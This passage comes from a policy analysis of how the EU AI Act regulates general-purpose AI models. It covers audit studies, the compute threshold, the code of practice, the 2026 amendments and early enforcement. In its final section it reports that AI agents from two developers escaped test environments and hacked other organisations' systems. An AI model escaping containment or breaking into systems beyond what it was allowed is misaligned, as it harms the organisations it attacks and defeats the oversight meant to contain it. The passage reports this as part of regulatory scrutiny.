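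Dunlop gave no historical examples in the interview, and the claim goes too far as a general statement about companies, because safety is often profitable. Businesses will look for another supplier if a model keeps giving them bad answers, and the public reporting proposed in the non-paper would have helped them do so. The claim is more convincing when the customer does not suffer the harm or cannot detect it. For example, a school may be happy with cheap, fast grading that treats some pupils unfairly. Dunlop's phrase "critical junctures" also narrows the claim to moments when safety is expensive, such as when a developer must decide whether to delay a release while a rival goes ahead.

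Another critic of the non-paper, the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, did offer an example. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* pointed to X, formerly Twitter, which had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation without the Commission being able to stop it. The example shows how easily a company can abandon a voluntary code. It fits the non-paper less well, because the three governments wanted adoption of the codes to be mandatory. But until they introduced sanctions, a developer that ignored its code would have risked little more than X did. *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), by the European think tank Open Future, also called for mandatory rules and described leaving them out as a gross mistake.

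### What the audit studies show

The strongest claim about self-assessment is in the Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing, which states that self-assessments and contracted audits "have consistently been proven to be lower quality" than audits by accredited third parties or governments. The briefing cites two studies, but neither establishes this. Dunlop was more modest when he spoke to Hendrix, calling third-party audits before sale "a good safety mechanism".

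Tepalagul and Lin (2015), in *Auditor Independence and Audit Quality*, reviewed research on financial auditing that nine leading journals had published between 1976 and 2013. They looked at four things that might compromise an outside auditor:

- the client's importance to the auditor;
- other services that the auditor sells to the client;
- the length of their relationship;
- the client's affiliation with the audit firm.

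The review found mixed evidence on how ties to a client affect outside auditors. That is a different question from whether outside auditors do better than companies that check themselves, and mixed findings cannot support the word "consistently" in any case.

The second study is more interesting, partly because it creates a problem for the institute's own proposal. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State. The state licensed the facilities and required strict procedures, but drivers chose where to take their cars. Most facilities also did repairs, so a satisfied driver might bring them thousands of dollars of business over the years.

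Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. To rule out that cars were cleaner in areas with many garages, Bennett and colleagues used a change in the testing rules. Cars built before 1996 took a tailpipe test that mechanics could manipulate, for example by testing another car instead, while newer cars took a computer-based test starting in 2004. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. When they faced competition, new facilities, which had few regular customers, were more lenient than established ones.

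These facilities had a state licence and inspected other people's cars, which makes them rather like the accredited auditors that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted. Since the drivers paid them, they could also be called contracted auditors, and the study would then support half of the briefing's claim. But that description would also fit many accredited bodies in Europe, because under EU product law a manufacturer normally chooses its notified body and pays for the assessment. If developers could do this with foundation models, notified bodies that wanted their business would have a similar reason to be lenient.

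The institute could answer this objection by suggesting that the AI Office choose the auditors and pay them from the mandatory fee on large developers, though the briefing did not propose using the fee for audits. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* later described a similar solution, in which an independent non-profit would run a shared fund and assessors would have no direct commercial ties to the companies they assessed.

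The emissions study is better evidence for Dunlop's claim about incentives than for the claim it accompanies in the briefing. Drivers benefited from a false pass, the garages kept their customers, and everyone else breathed the pollution. Competition between garages made this worse. But the garages already had a legal duty to test properly, so the study also suggests that binding rules may achieve little if nobody enforces them. The briefing made a similar point, citing Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests to argue that one check before sale is not enough.

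An outside auditor in late 2023 could have reported bad results more freely than the developer, but would have had to rely on much the same limited tests. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* describes a later study in which the institute reviewed the literature and interviewed developers, testing companies and academics about evaluations of foundation models. The institute found that evaluations were useful but could not by themselves establish that products built on a model were safe.

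## The December 2023 deal compared with Dunlop's demands

Negotiators agreed on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, after a final session of about 36 hours. Under the deal, all developers of GPAI models would have binding duties, and developers of the most powerful models would have more. In *Base model regulation in the AI Act*, Fox (2023) contrasted these duties with "a mere voluntary commitment" but still saw gaps. The final text, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024, has the same two tiers.

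### The basic duties

Article 53 covers every GPAI model on the EU market. The developer has to:

- document how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand it and meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

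Only the training summary has to be public. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, notes that Parliament's June 2023 text had put more emphasis on public disclosure.

The start-up that sells essay-grading software would learn what kinds of data the developer used, where the data came from and how it was filtered. The developer describes its methods for detecting bias in the file for the AI Office, which the start-up does not receive. The developer does not have to correct a bias under either documentation requirement. For most models, then, the Act is closer to the three governments' model cards than to Parliament's Article 28b.

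Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties if the model's parameters are public and anyone may use, change and share the model. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

### The compute threshold

The European Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models at any given time or from others with an equivalent impact. This is hard to measure directly, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Under *Article 51*, in the Commission's consolidated text, a model is presumed to belong in the stricter tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on numbers.

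A common estimate of this figure is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training program works out how to improve it. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

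6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is almost four times the threshold, so the model falls in the stricter tier even though anyone can download it. The largest version of Llama 2, which Dunlop had used to argue against an open-source exemption, had 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. By the same formula, that gives 8.4 × 10²³, about a twelfth of the threshold. Llama 2 would still probably not have qualified for the open-source exemption, because its licence restricts companies with very many users, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do not accept such licences as open source. The guidelines therefore draw part of the distinction Dunlop wanted between volunteer projects and commercial releases.

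A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model does not pose systemic risks. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII, copied in SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024). These criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, training compute, capabilities, and the numbers of business customers and other users. Most of them resemble measures in the institute's briefing, but the annex leaves out the briefing's suggestions to count the compute used to run a model and the number of high-risk systems built on it.

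The number of models above the threshold grew quickly. In December 2023 Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties knew of only one, GPT-4, though Google had not disclosed the compute for its Gemini model. By August 2024 there were an estimated eight, according to Stanford CRFM, and by March 2025 the research group Epoch AI counted about 25. A fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper, including some well behind the leaders. It can also miss a model that becomes capable through better training methods. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary", but in July 2026 it was still 10²⁵.

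Under Article 55, developers in the stricter tier must evaluate their models, including through red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect their models against theft and attack. Developers in either tier who breach their duties can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Bird & Bird's *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*.

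### How the demands fared

The table compares the Ada Lovelace Institute's demands on foundation models with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Demand in the briefing | Result | What the Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's Article 28b in full | Partly met | Documentation for most models; risk reduction and cybersecurity only in the stricter tier |
| No escape by disclaimer (the Council's Article 4c) | Met | No disclaimer releases a model's developer from Articles 53 or 55 |
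| Notification of large training runs, with compute and evaluation results | Partly met | Notification only for models that reach the threshold |
| Third-party conformity assessment before sale | Absent | Developers can evaluate their own models and need no approval |
| Staged release through structured access | Absent | Developers choose how to release a model |
| Complaint channel run by the developer | Partly met | Downstream companies can complain to the AI Office; developers in the stricter tier report serious incidents |
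| Products that name their underlying model | Absent | People must learn that they are dealing with AI, but not which model |
| Same rules for open-source models | Partly met | Exemption from documentation duties, but not in the stricter tier |
| Central AI Office with powers of inspection | Partly met | The office can demand documents, test models and restrict sales, but has no power to inspect model developers' premises |
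| Mandatory fee on large developers | Absent | No such fee |
| Power to add duties for significant models | Partly met | The Commission can move a model into the stricter tier, but the Act fixes the duties there |
| Review of thresholds every 12 months | Partly met | Updates when necessary, at no set interval |
| Researcher access and a safe harbour for auditors | Absent | No such right for outside researchers |
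| EU Benchmarking Institute | Absent | The Commission only encourages work on benchmarks |

Dunlop's side did best on the principle that the company that builds a model has legal duties of its own, and worst on checks before release. The notification duty comes closest to such a check, because developers plan their computing use in advance and usually know before training begins whether a model will pass the threshold. The AI Office therefore gets the early warning the institute wanted, but it cannot hold back a release until an outside body approves the model.

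The idea behind Article 4c also survived in a narrower form. Article 25 deals with companies that turn someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider normally has to give them information and technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody may make this change. This exception does not affect the duties in Articles 53 and 55, but it could still leave a small company without help because of a sentence in its supplier's terms.

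### What the three governments gained

France, Germany and Italy had asked for codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, but the Act has legal duties and fines. The three countries did rather well on the details, though. Developers do not have to reduce the risks of GPAI models below the threshold, and only one known model, which was American, was above it in December 2023. The open-source exemption also suited Mistral, which was releasing its models for download at the time.

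The timetable included something like the observation period in the non-paper. The duties applied from 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), but the Commission could not fine model developers until a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Unlike in the non-paper, fines do not depend on repeated breaches or on a new law.

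Campaigners noticed how much the governments had won. In *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, the European AI & Society Fund's collection of reactions, Shrishak objected that most GPAI models would mainly face transparency duties, without risk assessments, cybersecurity requirements or third-party assessments. Matthias Spielkamp, the director of AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the transparency rules but had wanted accountability across the value chain. The collection also lists a Politico article headlined "France's Mistral takes a victory lap". Two days after the deal, Hacker (2023) called the agreement extremely important in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* but criticised its treatment of foundation models and open source.

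The fund says the Ada Lovelace Institute commented in MIT Technology Review that December. The institute issued its formal statement on 30 January 2024, when some governments were still hesitating. In it, Michael Birtwistle, the institute's associate director for law and policy, called the text a "workable, pragmatic compromise" and urged governments and Parliament to approve it (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024). He warned that blocking the Act or delaying it until 2025 would take the EU "back to square one". The member states' ambassadors approved the text three days later. Birtwistle was trying to get the law passed, so his statement is weak evidence of how satisfied the institute was with the GPAI rules.

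### Dunlop's verdict on the code of practice

Dunlop was less positive about the code of practice. In his early 2024 interview with the European AI Fund, he said he expected an "industry-led voluntary code" that was "unlikely to offer a meaningful form of accountability" and wanted secondary legislation to make its outcomes binding. He also hoped work on the AI Liability Directive would restart, but in February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal.

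His forecast that industry would lead the drafting of the code was mostly wrong. The AI Office organised the work and appointed 13 independent experts to chair it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on the drafts. Developers still had considerable influence, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained in 2025 that they had better access to the drafters than civil society did.

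The text also became weaker as it was redrafted. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said the safeguards in the third draft, published in March 2025, were "considerably diluted from the first draft". It covered fewer risks and seemed to offer whistleblowers less protection. Marcus thought the draft largely collected what companies already did or had promised to do, so for the time being it would help more with compliance than with raising standards. She still welcomed it overall, partly because it had become harder for developers to exempt themselves from independent assessment. She added that the only European developer then above the threshold had called the Act workable, which is evidence against the governments' earlier fears.

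The experts published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all GPAI developers, and its chapter on safety and security is for those in the stricter tier. The safety chapter contains several of the institute's demands that the Act had left out:

- Developers must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They may skip this if the model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early and cannot find a suitable evaluator.
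- After release, they must give a number of independent evaluators free access to the model, and must not retaliate against those who test it responsibly.
- Staged access appears in a list of possible safety measures, though developers do not have to choose it.

This is much weaker than conformity assessment by a notified body. The developer usually chooses the evaluator, which creates the same problem as in the New York garages, where inspectors depended on the drivers whose cars they tested. The developer also sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks around the time of release, but does not have to wait for approval. Even so, developers who follow the code accept more outside testing than the Act requires.

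Most large developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. So did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two European companies that had argued against regulating models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta's refusal confirms Dunlop's point that a company can stay out of a voluntary code, but it does not show that the company escapes accountability by doing so. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces Article 55, a developer in the stricter tier that does not follow an approved code has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The company therefore has to justify its approach to a regulator that can fine it, which the non-paper would not have required.

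### The 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, part of a wider effort to simplify EU digital law, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It did not change the threshold or either tier of duties (Articles 51, 53 and 55). But it removed one route to what Dunlop had asked for, the Commission's power under the original Article 56 to approve a code through an implementing act and give it general validity throughout the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

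The legislators reasoned that codes have limited legal effect and that approval in this form was "not strictly necessary". This is consistent with treating a code as one of several ways to comply, an approach Dunlop thought insufficient. The Commission can still write common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, but it judged the 2025 code adequate that August, so it has no obvious reason to write them.

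Other amendments moved towards the institute's position. Article 25 now explicitly requires the supplier of an AI model used in a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the system's provider, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. A supplier that breaks this rule can be fined. This could help the essay-grading start-up more than a general description of training data would. However, the same regulation postponed the high-risk rules for education from August 2026 to December 2027, so the change does little for the start-up or its supplier before then.

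The AI Office also gained powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, such as a chatbot. It can now inspect the company's premises in the EU and appoint independent auditors. If such a system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment before sale, the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body at the provider's expense, so the provider cannot choose a lenient assessor. The European Union did not extend this arrangement to the models themselves, where the institute had most wanted outside assessment. The amendments also require the AI Office to have adequate resources, but they do not name a sum or introduce the fee that the briefing had proposed.

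### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over GPAI developers took full effect on 2 August 2026. Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the AI Office could now gain access to models and restrict them from the market, and that it would probably start with safety and security.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was looking into both companies by mid-October. The Commission had reportedly asked them how they tested and contained their models.

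Both companies had signed the code's safety and security chapter, but the incidents still happened. This supports Dunlop's doubts about relying on a code, but it is only a limited test of his remedy. Making the same text legally binding would not by itself have made the test environments more secure, although the threat of a fine might have made the companies more careful. The incidents also predate most or all of the period in which the Commission could impose fines.

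Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act does not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give some support to a wider reading, since they count a model's life from the start of its main training run and expect developers to manage systemic risks throughout. If the lawyers are right, the Act leaves a gap before release, when the institute had asked for the most supervision. The institute's proposals would have given regulators early access to new models and given outside auditors a reason to ask how developers tested them, though an audit can easily miss a badly configured test.

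Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. The investigations could lead to fines and would concern agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.
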